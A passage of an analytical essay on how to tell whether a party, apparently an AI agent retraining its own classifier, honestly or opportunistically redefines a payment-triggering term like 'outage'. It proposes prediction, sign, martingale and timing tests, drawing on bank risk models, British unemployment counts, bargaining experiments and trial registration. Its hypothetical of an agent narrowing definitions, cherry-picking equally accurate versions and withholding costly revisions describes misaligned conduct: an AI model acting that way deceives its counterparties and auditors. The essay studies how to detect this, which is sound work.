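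Aberdein's test requires the reviser to be open about the theory behind the new meaning and to explain why the old word, rather than a new one, should have that meaning. A could have called complete failures "hard outages" and left "outage" alone without any loss to its engineers. Better forecasts of repair times therefore do not justify narrowing the word that triggers payment, and A needs another reason.

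### A prediction test with no money at stake

A can support its claim of improvement by showing that the new concept predicts better on held-out incidents, which A did not use in retraining. Those incidents should also have no bearing on any duty. For example, they might come from a free service whose users receive no credits.

The second condition matters because a label can affect the outcome it is supposed to predict. If A sends its best engineers to every "outage" because each one costs it 100, those repairs will be quick whatever the cause. Customers who receive a credit may also be less likely to leave. The contract should cause neither effect on the free service.

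The test compares two predictors that are identical except that one uses the old categories and the other the new ones. Both learn from the same earlier incidents and then predict the held-out ones. Testing on the incidents used for learning would favour the new categories, because splitting a category can only improve the fit, even if the split is meaningless.

Suppose the free service has 100 held-out incidents that the old version of A would have called outages. In 60 the service failed completely, and repairs took 30 minutes on average. In the other 40 it was slow, and repairs took 90 minutes. Within each group, repair times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The old concept can predict only the overall average, 54 minutes, for every incident. If both predictors have learned the right averages, their mean squared errors are:

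old concept: 20² + 0.6 × 0.4 × (90 − 30)² = 1,264

new concept: 20² = 400

Taking square roots, the typical error falls from about 36 minutes to 20. A's engineers would be right to adopt the distinction.

Suppose B wanted the credits because outages drive its customers away. If 6 per cent of affected users leave within a month after either kind of incident, the split does not help predict customer losses. A would need a large sample to show reliably whether the departure rates differ. With 100 affected users in each group and true departure rates of 6 and 12 per cent, an ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level would miss the difference about two times in three.

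A good result on repair times could justify separating slow incidents from other outages, but not excluding them from the credits. A could keep them as a subcategory of "outage", go on paying for them, and predict repair times just as well. To justify the exclusion, A would need evidence about the purpose of the credits, such as a finding that slow service costs B almost nothing.

The test is more useful for catching bad revisions than for clearing A. If the new concept predicts worse and also lowers A's bill, A can hardly defend it as an improvement, and some banks' lower risk estimates were in fact less informative. A pass does little to clear A, because a self-interested reviser can choose a concept that predicts well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90 per cent of honest revisions and 80 per cent of opportunistic ones pass. If B initially puts the probability of opportunism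 at 20 per cent, a pass lowers it only to about 18 per cent, while a failure raises it to 33 per cent.

### Whales in court

*Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, by the Historical Society of the New York Courts, summarises a case in which the party with the better concept also stood to gain from it. To protect the public from contaminated oil, state law required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in New York, and set a penalty of $25 per barrel for failing to comply. Samuel Judd had bought three barrels of whale oil that no one had inspected, and James Maurice, an inspector, sued him for the penalty. Judd argued that whale oil was not fish oil.

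Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history at Columbia, testified for Judd that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". Maurice's lawyers offered evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, and quoted scripture in support. The jury took 15 minutes to decide for Maurice.

Mitchill's classification would easily pass a held-out test. Someone who groups whales with mammals can predict that a newly discovered species of whale will have lungs and suckle its young. Zoologists also had no reason to draw the line for Judd's benefit, so their revision was probably an honest refinement. Judd's reliance on it is more suspect, because it would have saved him $75. If the penalty had applied to the oil of mammals, he would presumably have preferred the older usage. A reviser can borrow a concept that other people developed honestly, so the quality of the concept is little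 evidence of why the reviser adopted it.

The better zoology also didn't settle what Judd owed, because the question was what "fish oil" meant in a law about contamination. A barrel of whale oil can be contaminated whether or not whales are fish. Maurice, an inspector trying to collect a penalty, had his own interest in the old meaning.

Judd asked for a new trial. The judge, Richard Riker, knew that the legislature was considering a new bill and waited. The new law limited inspection to fish liver oil. Riker took this as implicitly confirming that the old law had covered whale oil, and refused. By the same reasoning, if A asked to exclude slow services from the contract, that would suggest the contract had included them. This inference is fairly weak, because people also amend texts to remove doubt. It could also discourage an honest reviser from asking for an amendment.

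### Choosing among equally good concepts

Even if A accepts all this and shows that its split predicts both repair times and customer losses, there may be several places to draw the line that predict about equally well. Brun says one should not generally expect a single replacement to beat all its rivals. In the table's invented example, A can choose what share of requests must fail before an incident counts as an outage.

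| Share of requests that must fail | Typical error in predicted repair time | Outages in the log | A's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.6 minutes | 37 | 3,700 |
| 70% | 20.1 minutes | 33 | 3,300 |
| 90% | 20.3 minutes | 28 | 2,800 |
| 99% | 26.0 minutes | 21 | 2,100 |

With 100 held-out incidents, an error of about 20 minutes is uncertain by roughly 1.4 minutes, so the test can't show which of the first three rows is most accurate. It does give A a reason to reject the 99 per cent line, which would have been cheapest. But A's bill still varies by 900 across the first three rows, and A can choose the 90 per cent line and truthfully say that no other line is clearly more accurate.

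A saves more if it tries more candidate refinements. Suppose many refinements predict equally well, and the bill under each is independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 2,800 and 5,200. If A tries one refinement and keeps it, A will owe 4,000 on average. If A keeps the cheapest of three, the average falls to 3,400, and with nine it falls to 3,040. Every candidate passes the prediction test, so B sees no loss of accuracy. Payoff-shaped drift can produce the same saving if the operator trains nine versions and keeps the most profitable.

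Carnap's tie-breaker, simplicity, doesn't help here, because "at least 50 per cent" is as simple as "at least 90 per cent". Similarity may work better. B could propose that, among lines that predict equally well, A should use the one that changes the fewest old verdicts. If A cares only about prediction, it has no reason to object. If it insists on the 90 per cent line, it should be able to name another advantage, such as fewer false alerts for its engineers, which B can also check. But B can make this proposal only if it knows what other candidates A trained.

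## Whether the changes favour the party that makes them

If A can choose among several equally good definitions of "outage", B can learn little about why A adopted one from how good it is. B may learn more from whether A's changes tend to favour A. A party that revises its terms because it has learned something should sometimes end up owing more, so B has grounds for suspicion if A's revisions nearly always reduce what A owes. How strong those grounds are depends on how often honest revisions happen to favour the party that makes them, and that rate is hard to find.

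### Why honest learning has no predictable direction

Suppose A and B let an arbitrator settle doubtful incidents, and A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the arbitrator will call incident 412 an outage. A is about to read the server logs, which it thinks are as likely as not to show lost requests. If they do, its estimate will rise to 90 per cent, and if they don't, it will fall to 30 per cent. The average of 90 and 30 is 60, which is A's estimate before it reads the logs.

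The same is true of any *Bayesian*, meaning anyone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. If H is the ruling and E is the evidence, then:

Pr(H) = Pr(E) × Pr(H | E) + Pr(not E) × Pr(H | not E)

The left side is A's present belief, and the right side is the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely A thinks each one is. This makes A's belief a *martingale*, meaning that the best forecast of its next value is its present value. If A expected the logs to lower its estimate on average, it should already have lowered it.

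A's expected bill is 100 times the sum of its probabilities over all the incidents, so the expected bill is a martingale too. An honest A may well owe less after retraining, but it shouldn't have been able to predict that.

Nor should anything else that A knew beforehand predict the direction of the change. If f is any such quantity, then on average:

f × (new belief − old belief) = 0

An auditor can choose f to test a particular suspicion. *Martingale Score* (2025), a study of reasoning in language models, uses the model's starting belief as f. It fits a line relating the change in belief to the starting belief, and a positive slope means that the model tends to become more confident in what it already believed. B would instead use the payoff, to check whether A's beliefs tend to move towards the answers that save A money.

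Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, built a general test on the same property. They measure the movement of a belief p by adding up its squared changes, and its uncertainty by p(1 − p). For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, someone watching two fair coin tosses starts with a belief of 1/4 that both will be heads, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to 0, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 3/16 to 0.

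When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, the forecasters' beliefs moved about 20 per cent too much. An algorithm that predicted baseball games also failed the test, with predictions that moved slightly too little, so a small failure isn't evidence of a motive.

However, this test suits B poorly, because it detects beliefs that drift towards or away from 1/2 and ignores any step that starts at 1/2. If A began at 1/2 for every slow incident and always ended at 1/4, the movement and the fall in uncertainty would both be 1/16, and A would pass the test. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests suit drift towards one particular answer, but that the tester then has to know which answer the person would like to reach. B knows which answer A would like, because A saves 100 whenever an incident is not an outage.

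The martingale property holds for A's probabilities, but it can fail for A's yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that each of 40 entries in the log is an outage, and certain that no other entry is. It counts 40 outages and owes 4,000, although it expects a closer look to confirm only 36. A can then honestly predict that its bill will fall by about 400. B can avoid this problem by asking A to record a probability with each verdict.

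The property also requires the question to stay the same, and A changed the question when it redefined "outage". How an arbitrator would rule under the original contract is a fixed question, so A's forecasts of the answer should not shift in a predictable direction. But which definition A ought to use from now on is partly a choice, and A can always choose the cheaper one without violating the rules of probability.

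### Counting revisions instead of cases

The simplest check of direction is the *sign test*, which calculates how often fair coin flips would give a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. Of the 18 incidents that A reclassified, 15 moved in its favour. Fair coins would give 15 or more heads in 18 flips about 0.4 per cent of the time, so the result looks like strong evidence against A.

But A may have reclassified these 18 incidents through only two revisions, one in each direction. Excluding slow services from "outage" removed all 15 incidents at once, and some other change added the remaining 3. Two revisions are too few to show B whether A's changes tend to favour A. B has to count revisions rather than incidents, so it needs a history of the revisions.

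Suppose A has revised its terms ten times under the contract, and nine of the revisions favoured A. If honest revisions are equally likely to favour A or B, the chance of at least nine favouring A is about 1.1 per cent. But if 70 per cent of honest revisions favour the reviser, the chance is about 15 per cent, so B has much less reason to complain.

The likelihood ratio depends heavily on how often an honest party's revisions are favourable to that party. The table assumes that 90 per cent of an opportunist's revisions are favourable and that B initially put the probability of opportunism at 20 per cent.

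| Honest revisions that favour the reviser | Chance of at least 9 in 10 if A is honest | Likelihood ratio for exactly 9 in 10 | B's new estimate of opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 40 | 91% |
| 70% | 15% | 3.2 | 44% |
| 80% | 38% | 1.4 | 27% |

The same record could therefore be strong enough to justify ending the contract or too weak to justify much at all. More revisions would strengthen the evidence, but slowly. If the honest rate is 70 per cent, B would need about 32 revisions, with the same nine in ten favourable, to have evidence as strong as ten revisions provide when the honest rate is 50 per cent. Even an agent that retrains every month would take nearly three years to produce that many.

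These figures assume that revisions are independent, which they may not be. If A's operator once told its labellers to be strict about outages, that one instruction could make every later retraining shift in the same direction. Ten revisions would then give B something closer to one piece of evidence than ten.

The sign test also ignores size. Under the martingale property, honest changes average zero, but the numbers of rises and falls can still be very uneven. If A gives each doubtful incident a 10 per cent chance of being an outage and later learns the truth, nine in ten of its estimates will fall to zero and one in ten will jump to 100 per cent. The nine falls of 10 points offset the one rise of 90. As with individual incidents, B should therefore add up the money as well as count the rises and falls.

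### Where the honest base rate comes from

B could look at A's revisions of terms that carry no payment, or at how other companies revise the same term. But terms without payments may differ in kind from terms with them, and other companies may have the same interest as A. A second party's verdict on the same case would be better, as when several banks lend to one borrower. B shouldn't assume a rate of 50 per cent, because concepts can drift steadily in one direction for reasons unconnected with money.

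Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found one such reason in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some participants. By the end, those participants were calling dots "blue" that they had rejected earlier. The judgments of people who saw a steady mix hardly changed.

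Nobody gained by widening the concept of blue. In one version of the experiment, Levari and colleagues told some participants to be consistent and offered some of them money for it, but their concepts widened anyway. When they made blue dots more common instead of rarer, the concept narrowed. They found the same widening when threatening faces became rare, and when unethical research proposals became rare for participants playing members of an ethics board.

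If people classify A's incidents, B can therefore expect the meaning of "outage" to depend on how many outages there have been. In a good year, the classifiers would start to count milder failures, which would cost A money. In a bad year, they would let milder failures pass, which would save A money when its bill was highest. If the revisions made in a bad year favour A, this drift may be the only reason. It is neither honest refinement, because A has learned nothing about its servers, nor opportunism, because it would have happened with the payoffs reversed.

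The direction of this effect is disputed. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point to a large body of research, mostly on visual search, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. If judgments about outages followed that pattern, a year with few outages would narrow the concept of an outage.

A trained network may also behave differently from a person. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a small network with a short-term memory on 1,000 examples. The two categories were about equally common in the first half, but one made up only about 10 per cent of the second half. When they tested the network on a similarly uneven set, it correctly classified almost every member of the common category but only 61 per cent of the rare one. They argue that this is expected of models that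 learn by maximising accuracy, because favouring the common category reduces total errors.

The network had only a single hidden unit, so it is weak evidence about a large modern model. But if the result carries over, a good year would lead A's retrained model to overlook some real outages, and A's bill would fall for a reason unrelated to the bill. If people also label the training data, the two effects might partly cancel out. B would do best to estimate the base rate from the same kind of model, trained on data from the same kind of labeller, since a rate taken from human psychology could have the wrong sign.

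### What nobody can rule out

Molavi (2021) proves in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality* that it is almost impossible for B to show that A's changes of belief are irrational if B doesn't know what A expected to see. Without that knowledge, B can't count on avoiding the base rate this way.

In his example, an agent gives a proposition a probability of 0.5 and then receives private information. With probability 1/4 its belief rises to 0.8, and with probability 3/4 it rises to 1. The belief rises in both cases, which seems to violate the martingale property.

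Yet the agent may be updating perfectly. Suppose it expected one of three signals, with a 31.25 per cent chance of one that would raise its belief to 0.8, a 25 per cent chance of one that would raise it to 1, and a 43.75 per cent chance of one that would lower it to 0. The weighted average of these possible beliefs is 0.5, so the agent's expectations were consistent. But it was wrong about the world, where the signal that would lower its belief never arrives. An observer sees only what happens, not the expectations that the martingale property concerns.

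Molavi's theorem shows that an observer can explain almost any pattern of beliefs in this way. When there are finitely many possibilities, the only pattern the observer can rule out is an agent coming to believe something it had previously given zero probability. The observer can rule out no more by watching a huge number of identical agents, following them for longer, seeing some of their information or knowing that their starting beliefs about the proposition were accurate.

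A can use the same defence, saying that it had expected some of the new data to show that slow services are as bad as dead ones, and that no such data turned up. B cannot refute this by looking at A's beliefs before and after retraining.

Still, the theorem is about what is possible, and B wants to know what is likely. To explain why nine in ten revisions favoured it, A may have to claim that it repeatedly misjudged what its data would show and that the surprises happened to save it money. That could be true, but B can reasonably consider it unlikely. Whether A is rational also doesn't fully settle whether its revisions are honest, since an agent can update flawlessly on data that its operator picked to lower the bill, and an honest neural network may not be Bayesian at all.

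The test works again if the observer knows more. If the agent's beliefs about how its data arise are correct, as they may be in a laboratory where the experimenter explains the procedure, its beliefs should show no trend, and Molavi's agent fails. The test also works if the observer knows every signal the agent could receive. Molavi cites a result by Shmaya and Yariv that the starting belief must then lie within the range of possible later beliefs, and 0.5 does not lie between 0.8 and 1. Finally, the observer could ask the agent for all its relevant beliefs, including what data it expects. Those answers would fix in advance what the agent should conclude from each result.

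B could therefore ask A for forecasts before each retraining. A would state what the new incidents might show, how likely each result is, and what it would owe on the test cases under each result. If A forecasts no change on average and its bill keeps falling, B has evidence that doesn't depend on guessing what A expected. A could forecast a fall instead, but then it would have to explain why it was still using the old estimate.

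### Banks that model their own risk

Large banks are among the few parties that revise one term often enough for anyone to study the direction of the changes. A bank that lends out borrowed money will fail if the loan goes bad, unless it can cover the loss with its own funds, called *capital*. Regulators require more capital from banks that take more risk. To measure the risk of its trading, a bank can use a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, its own model.

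The model estimates the ten-day loss that the bank should exceed only 1 per cent of the time. A lower estimate reduces the capital the bank must hold. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital, partly because tax rules and public guarantees favour debt. Finding less "risk" therefore reduces a bank's obligations, much as finding less "outage" reduces A's, and in both cases the party with the obligation applies the term.

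Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, searched the public reports of 17 American, Canadian and European banks for changes to these models between 2002 and 2019. She found 252, of which 146 lowered the capital requirement, 96 raised it and 10 had no clear effect. About 60 per cent of the changes with a clear effect favoured the bank.

If each change were a fair coin flip, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. However, JPMorgan Chase alone reported 23 reductions and 4 increases, and without it the chance rises to about 2 per cent. Counting each bank once makes the result less dependent on any single bank. Fourteen of the 17 banks made more reductions than increases, and the chance of at least 14 heads in 17 fair coin flips is about 0.6 per cent. Several of the 14 were close to even, though, such as Credit Suisse with 18 reductions and 17 increases.

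Reductions from model changes were larger than increases, as well as more common. For the 11 banks that published figures, mostly from late 2013, the average quarterly reduction was about $126 million and the average increase about $52 million. This differs from a pattern that honest learning can produce, in which a few large increases offset many small reductions.

That is good evidence that the changes tend to favour the banks, but the cause could be innocent. If a bank's first model is deliberately cautious, better data will tend to lower its estimates. Sizova's own figures give this some support. An accurate model would have underestimated a day's loss about 0.63 times a quarter, while the banks' models did so only 0.38 times on average. But the banks' rate rose from about 0.1 before 2007, when the models looked far too cautious, to about 1.1 in 2007–2010, a period that included the financial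 crisis.

The amount of opportunism implied by the 60 per cent figure depends on how often honest revisions are favourable. If half of honest revisions and 90 per cent of opportunistic ones are favourable, as in the earlier table, about a quarter of the banks' revisions would have to be opportunistic. If caution alone makes 60 per cent of honest revisions favourable, all of the banks' revisions could be honest. In either case, the figures cannot show whether any particular revision was dishonest.

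Other evidence makes the innocent explanation less convincing. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that the risk a bank reports varies systematically with its simulation method, the holding period it assumes and the amount of past data it uses. Banks with little equity capital chose less conservative methods. Those banks would presumably find a higher capital requirement hardest to meet, so they seem to choose the methods that benefit them. But a bank could still understate its risk without meaning to, because oversimplified models and wrong assumptions can have the same effect, as Beyer and Kund point out in a working paper published by the European Central Bank.

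Regulators penalise underestimates. Under the older rules, a bank whose losses exceeded its daily estimate on five or more days in a year had to hold up to a third more capital. Sizova calculates that this extra capital averaged at least $11 million a quarter, far less than the typical reduction from a model change. On average, the models underestimated losses less often after a revision. But when the bank was already under a penalty, revisions were associated with about four times as many underestimates.

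### The British unemployment count

A government has an interest in a low unemployment figure, and in the 1980s the British government repeatedly changed how it calculated that figure. In a written answer published in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, for 6 October 1986, the employment secretary, Lord Young of Graffham, listed six changes since 1979 that had a discernible effect on the adult unemployment figure.

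| Change | Estimated effect on the count |
|---|---|
| Fortnightly instead of more frequent attendance at benefit offices, October 1979 | +20,000 |
| Higher benefit rate for some men over 60, November 1981 | −37,000 |
| Counting benefit claimants instead of people registered at jobcentres, October 1982 | −190,000 |
| Men mainly aged 60 and over no longer had to attend a benefit office, 1983 Budget | −162,000 |
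| Correction of records in Northern Ireland, July 1985 | −5,000 |
| Compiling the figures two weeks later, March 1986 | −50,000 |

Five of the six changes lowered the count, which favoured the government. If each change had been equally likely to raise or lower the count, five or more would have lowered it about 11 per cent of the time, so the number of favourable changes is weak evidence. The sizes are more striking, because the reductions add up to 444,000 and the only increase was 20,000.

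The government's critics kept a longer list, published by the journal Radical Statistics. It has 20 entries for 1979 to 1988, of which 16 lowered the count or the unemployment rate, one raised it and three have no estimate. If each of the 17 changes with an estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower the figure, independently of the others, the chance of at least 16 lowering it would be about 1 in 7,000. The list includes changes to benefit rules and job schemes. It also includes a new way of calculating the rate that added the self-employed and the armed forces to the workforce, which lowered the rate without removing anybody from the count.

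Ministers gave different counts of the changes. Lord Young said that only the switch to counting claimants could be regarded as a change of definition (Hansard, 15 May 1987). One minister reported two changes of method (Hansard, 28 October 1988), and another reported nine changes in coverage (Hansard, 20 February 1996). *The real level of unemployment* (1997), a report from Sheffield Hallam University, referred to more than thirty important changes since the early 1980s. Some of the growth in these counts came from later changes, but most of the disagreement is about what counts as a change. A and B would have the same argument unless they decided beforehand what counts as a revision.

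Many of the changes also had respectable reasons. The government stopped requiring unemployed people to register at jobcentres, which saved money and spared them a second visit, and the old count would then have been incomplete. The new count was 190,000 lower. Computerisation and more accurate records lowered it by 78,000, and leaving out people who registered but claimed no benefits lowered it by another 135,000, while adding severely disabled people raised it by 23,000. So one revision combined an improvement in accuracy, a narrower definition and a small change against the government's interest. B should ask A to break down its revisions in the same way, because one sound change can easily make the rest of a revision look sound too.

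The delay introduced in 1986 removed people who had already stopped being unemployed by the day of the count. This correction could hardly have raised the figure, because the old records were known to include too many people. When errors are mostly in one direction, honest corrections will mostly reverse it, so it is wrong to assume that half of them will favour the party that makes them.

Yorgos Vournas, in *Official statistics and the manipulation of conceptual and technical instruments*, describes how official unemployment could fall without any dishonesty by statisticians. Once the government counted only people who claimed benefits, every tightening of the benefit rules also lowered the official figure. *The real level of unemployment* likewise stresses that nobody was accusing government statisticians of having "fiddled the figures". They accurately counted claimants under eligibility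 rules that ministers controlled.

This complicates the reversed-payoff question. A government that wanted to spend less on benefits might have tightened the rules even if that had raised the unemployment figure. The lower figure would then be a welcome side effect. A could be in a similar position if the contract defined an outage by the alerts from A's own monitoring system. A might turn off some alerts to save its engineers' time, and B would lose credits even though the definition had not changed.

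An independent measure limits the damage. Britain also had a regular survey that asked a sample of people whether they were out of work, available to start within two weeks and had recently looked for a job. Changes to the benefit rules could not alter that survey's definition of unemployment. Similarly, B could keep its own record of failed requests and compare it with A's count of outages.

### Revisions that never reach the record

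A tally covers only the revisions that a party makes and others can see. Suppose A's engineers discover 20 sound improvements, half of which would lower A's bill and half of which would raise it. A adopts nine that lower it and one that raises it. B sees ten revisions, nine of which favour A, and all ten would pass a prediction test. A's opportunism lies in not adopting the other nine improvements that would raise its bill, and examining the ten it adopted would not reveal this.

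Banks also seem less likely to revise their risk models when the models keep underestimating losses, even though such models need repair. Sizova found that each additional day in the past year on which a bank's losses exceeded its estimate made the bank about 10 percentage points less likely to report changing its model, and about 4 points less likely to report a change that raised its capital requirement. Because past errors are not random, she isolated the part of their variation linked to stock-market volatility and the strength of national supervision. This makes the result more credible, but it still depends on those two factors affecting a bank's decision to revise only through its past errors.

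Banks also keep most details of their models secret, so her list contains only what they chose to report. The true share of favourable revisions would be above 60 per cent if banks preferred to publicise changes that made them look careful, and lower if they were keener to tell investors about capital they had saved. The public reports don't show which is more likely.

B can catch undisclosed revisions by having A reclassify the test cases after every update, including updates that A describes as routine. Revisions that A never makes are harder to catch, and a quota on favourable revisions wouldn't help because it limits only the revisions A does make. B could propose corrections that would cost A money, with evidence, and keep a list of those A refuses. If A demands much stronger evidence for changes that cost it money than for changes that save it money, B will be able to see the difference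 in that list, though not in A's own history of revisions.

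## Whether the change came when it paid

The timing test compares the dates when A revised a term with the dates when A learned how a particular reading would help or hurt A's interests. If the revisions cluster shortly after A learned this, A may have made them for its own advantage. B can use this test even when there are too few revisions for a sign test.

Suppose A serves 400 customers on the same terms as B, and a slowdown on 3 March affects all of them. If the slowdown counts as an outage, A owes 40,000 in credits. On 12 March, before paying any of them, A releases the update that separates "degraded service" from "outage".

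How suspicious this timing looks depends on how often costly incidents happen. If they happen at random about four times a year, there is about a 9 per cent chance of at least one in the nine days before an unrelated revision. If they happen once a fortnight on average, the chance is 47 per cent. Suppose, with another invented figure, that 60 per cent of opportunistic revisions follow a costly incident within nine days. If B initially put the probability of opportunism at 20 per cent, the timing raises it to 61 per cent in the first case but only to 24 per cent in the second.

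A may reply that it published a schedule in January that set the release for 12 March. The schedule shows that the incident didn't determine the release date, but A still had nine days after the incident to change the contents. B therefore needs to know when A settled the contents, for example when it froze the retraining data or saved the version it later released. If a version saved in January already separates the two categories, the March incident cannot have caused the split. Even then, A might have kept several finished revisions in reserve and released the one that had just become valuable, so an early draft clears A only if A would have released it anyway.

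With a longer history, B can test whether A's revisions cluster after costly incidents. Suppose A has had six such incidents in three years, and the 30-day periods after them do not overlap. These periods cover 180 of 1,095 days, or about 16 per cent. If A made ten revisions at times unrelated to the incidents, five or more would fall in those periods only about 1.5 per cent of the time. B has to choose the length of the period before looking at the revision dates, because trying 10, 30, 60 and 90 days gives B four chances to find a suspicious pattern.

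The absence of a cluster does much less to clear A. A has known since signing the contract that every outage costs 100, so it could have narrowed the term at any time. Payoff-shaped drift may leave no cluster, because it can produce favourable revisions at every scheduled release. The test mostly catches deliberate reinterpretation by a party that reacts to events.

### Experiments that change when people learn the stakes

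In real disputes, the effect of when someone learns the stakes is hard to separate from the effects of other events around that time. Experimenters can vary the timing alone.

In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to assess a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise but had little formal education, and others had the opposite strengths. Participants treated whichever strength the man had as more important for the job, although they did not see him as more streetwise or better educated than a woman with the same file. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, the criteria shifted in favour of the woman. In a third study, the discrimination disappeared among participants who committed to criteria before they learned the applicant's gender.

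"Qualified" works like an agreed term here. Participants agreed about the facts in the file but changed what the word required, much as A and B can agree about how slow a service was and disagree about whether it was an outage. The commitment also helps identify the cause, because if participants had simply held a sincere theory of what police chiefs need, stating it earlier should have made no difference.

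*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment with money at stake and an opposing party. Pairs of students read the same file on a Texas road accident, in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. A real judge had read the same material and awarded $30,560, but the students did not know the figure. Each student guessed the award and named a fair settlement, and earned a $1 bonus if the guess was within $5,000 of the judge's award. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 to them. Every five minutes without a settlement cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never settled, the judge's award applied.

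Some students learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant before reading the file. Others learned their role just before negotiating, after they had read the file and made their two judgments. Of the 94 pairs, about 28 per cent of those who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned them late. Landeo (2014) reviews this research in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* and reports that, among the pairs who knew early, plaintiffs also expected significantly higher awards than defendants did. The design was based on the hypothesis that people find it easier to interpret information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*).

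The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Early knowledge of roles again reduced settlements, but by much less, and their Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model with no effect. They still regard the replication as successful, which seems too favourable a reading. Their more useful finding for B is that the weight participants gave to the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role. People seem to become biased when deciding which considerations matter, and a reviser makes the same kind of decision when choosing which features define an outage.

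Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Practising lawyers overestimate their own side's chances, but Spamann (2024) notes that they also choose which side to work for, so some may have joined the side they already believed in. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reports biased judgments of fairness in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides had to say which other districts were comparable to theirs, and "comparable" is as open to interpretation as "outage". But Autor points out that this was not an experiment and that negotiators might have given strategic answers.

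### Why sincerity is little help

B might ask A's engineers whether the 3 March incident influenced them, and they might honestly say no. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that telling negotiators about the bias changed neither its size nor the number of settlements. The negotiators expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

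A more specific request, to list the weaknesses in one's own case, did work. Babcock and colleagues gave the same accident case to 49 pairs of business students and made this request of the students in about half the pairs before they negotiated. Of those pairs, 96 per cent settled, compared with 65 per cent of the others. The average gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's predictions of the award was about $4,700 in the pairs that listed weaknesses and about $21,800 in the others. B could similarly ask A, before A settles the definition, to write down the best reasons for counting slow services as outages.

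In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) tested this remedy on 468 students from 12 American law schools, randomly assigned to represent one side in an injury case. Listing weaknesses reduced bias when the students predicted what a judge would decide, but not when they judged what settlement would be fair. Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study of practising lawyers with real cases in which the remedy failed, and another study in which a 100-euro reward for accurate predictions did not reduce the bias. So B will probably get a less biased answer by asking A how an arbitrator would rule than by asking what definition would be fair, though perhaps not when A has a lot of money at stake.

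The participants in these experiments were all people, and a neural network is not assigned a role at a particular moment as they were. The nearest equivalent is when the credits start to affect training, either through the objective or through the operator's choice among candidate versions. If A fixed its categories before then, the payoff could not have shaped them. The experiments make it plausible that this order matters for A's engineers and managers, but they don't show how much it matters for the model.

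### Borrowers close to default

A company that borrows money often has to promise to keep some accounting measure, such as net worth or the ratio of debt to assets, within a limit. If it breaks this promise, called a *covenant*, the lender can demand early repayment or charge more. The company prepares its own accounts and has some freedom in how it does so. For example, it can report a higher profit now by spreading the cost of a machine over more years. So the company, like A, applies a term that determines what it owes, and a researcher can tell from its accounts roughly when the term started to matter.

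Sweeney (1994), in *Debt-covenant violations and managers' accounting responses*, compared 130 companies that had reported covenant violations with matched companies that had not. As the violators approached default, their managers tended to make accounting changes that increased reported income. They did so more when the lender could impose higher costs and when they had more freedom left to change their accounting. The link to the lender's costs strengthens the case that the changes were opportunistic, because companies that had merely found better accounting methods would have had no reason to find them more often when default cost more.

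Some of the discretion lies in estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, rather than in methods. *Debt covenant violation and manipulation of accruals* (DeFond and Jiambalvo, 1994) examined 94 companies that reported violations and found that such estimates were unusually favourable to income in the year before the violation. A could do the equivalent by keeping the definition of an outage but measuring failed requests more leniently, and B could miss the change.

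However, companies near default also tend to have honest reasons to revise their accounts, such as new managers or closed factories, and matching cannot remove all of these differences. The samples also include only companies that eventually breached their covenants, so they leave out any whose accounting changes prevented a breach. Healy and Palepu (1990), in *Effectiveness of accounting-based dividend covenants*, instead studied companies close to a limit on the dividends they could pay. These companies mostly cut their dividends and showed little sign of changing their accounting to avoid the limit. So even a party with a motive and the freedom to reinterpret an agreement may do what it promised.

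### Clinical trials with a dated promise

Medical researchers register a trial by publishing in advance which outcomes they will measure. They will judge the treatment by the *primary outcome*, such as deaths within a year. Without registration, they could measure twenty outcomes, define success by the one that improved, and claim they had always meant to test that one.

The COMPare project checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over several weeks in 2015 and 2016, and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a letter of correction (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019). On average, a trial correctly reported 76 per cent of its registered primary outcomes and added 5.4 undeclared new outcomes. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters.

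Researchers may change an outcome for good reasons, and the rules allow it if they declare the change. COMPare counted undeclared changes, but it did not establish whether the researchers had seen their results when they changed the outcomes, or whether the changes made the treatments look better. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu and colleagues (2009) could work out the effect of changing the primary outcome in 23 trials. In 19 of them, the change favoured a statistically significant result. Significant results are easier to publish, so changes in this direction fit the researchers' interest.

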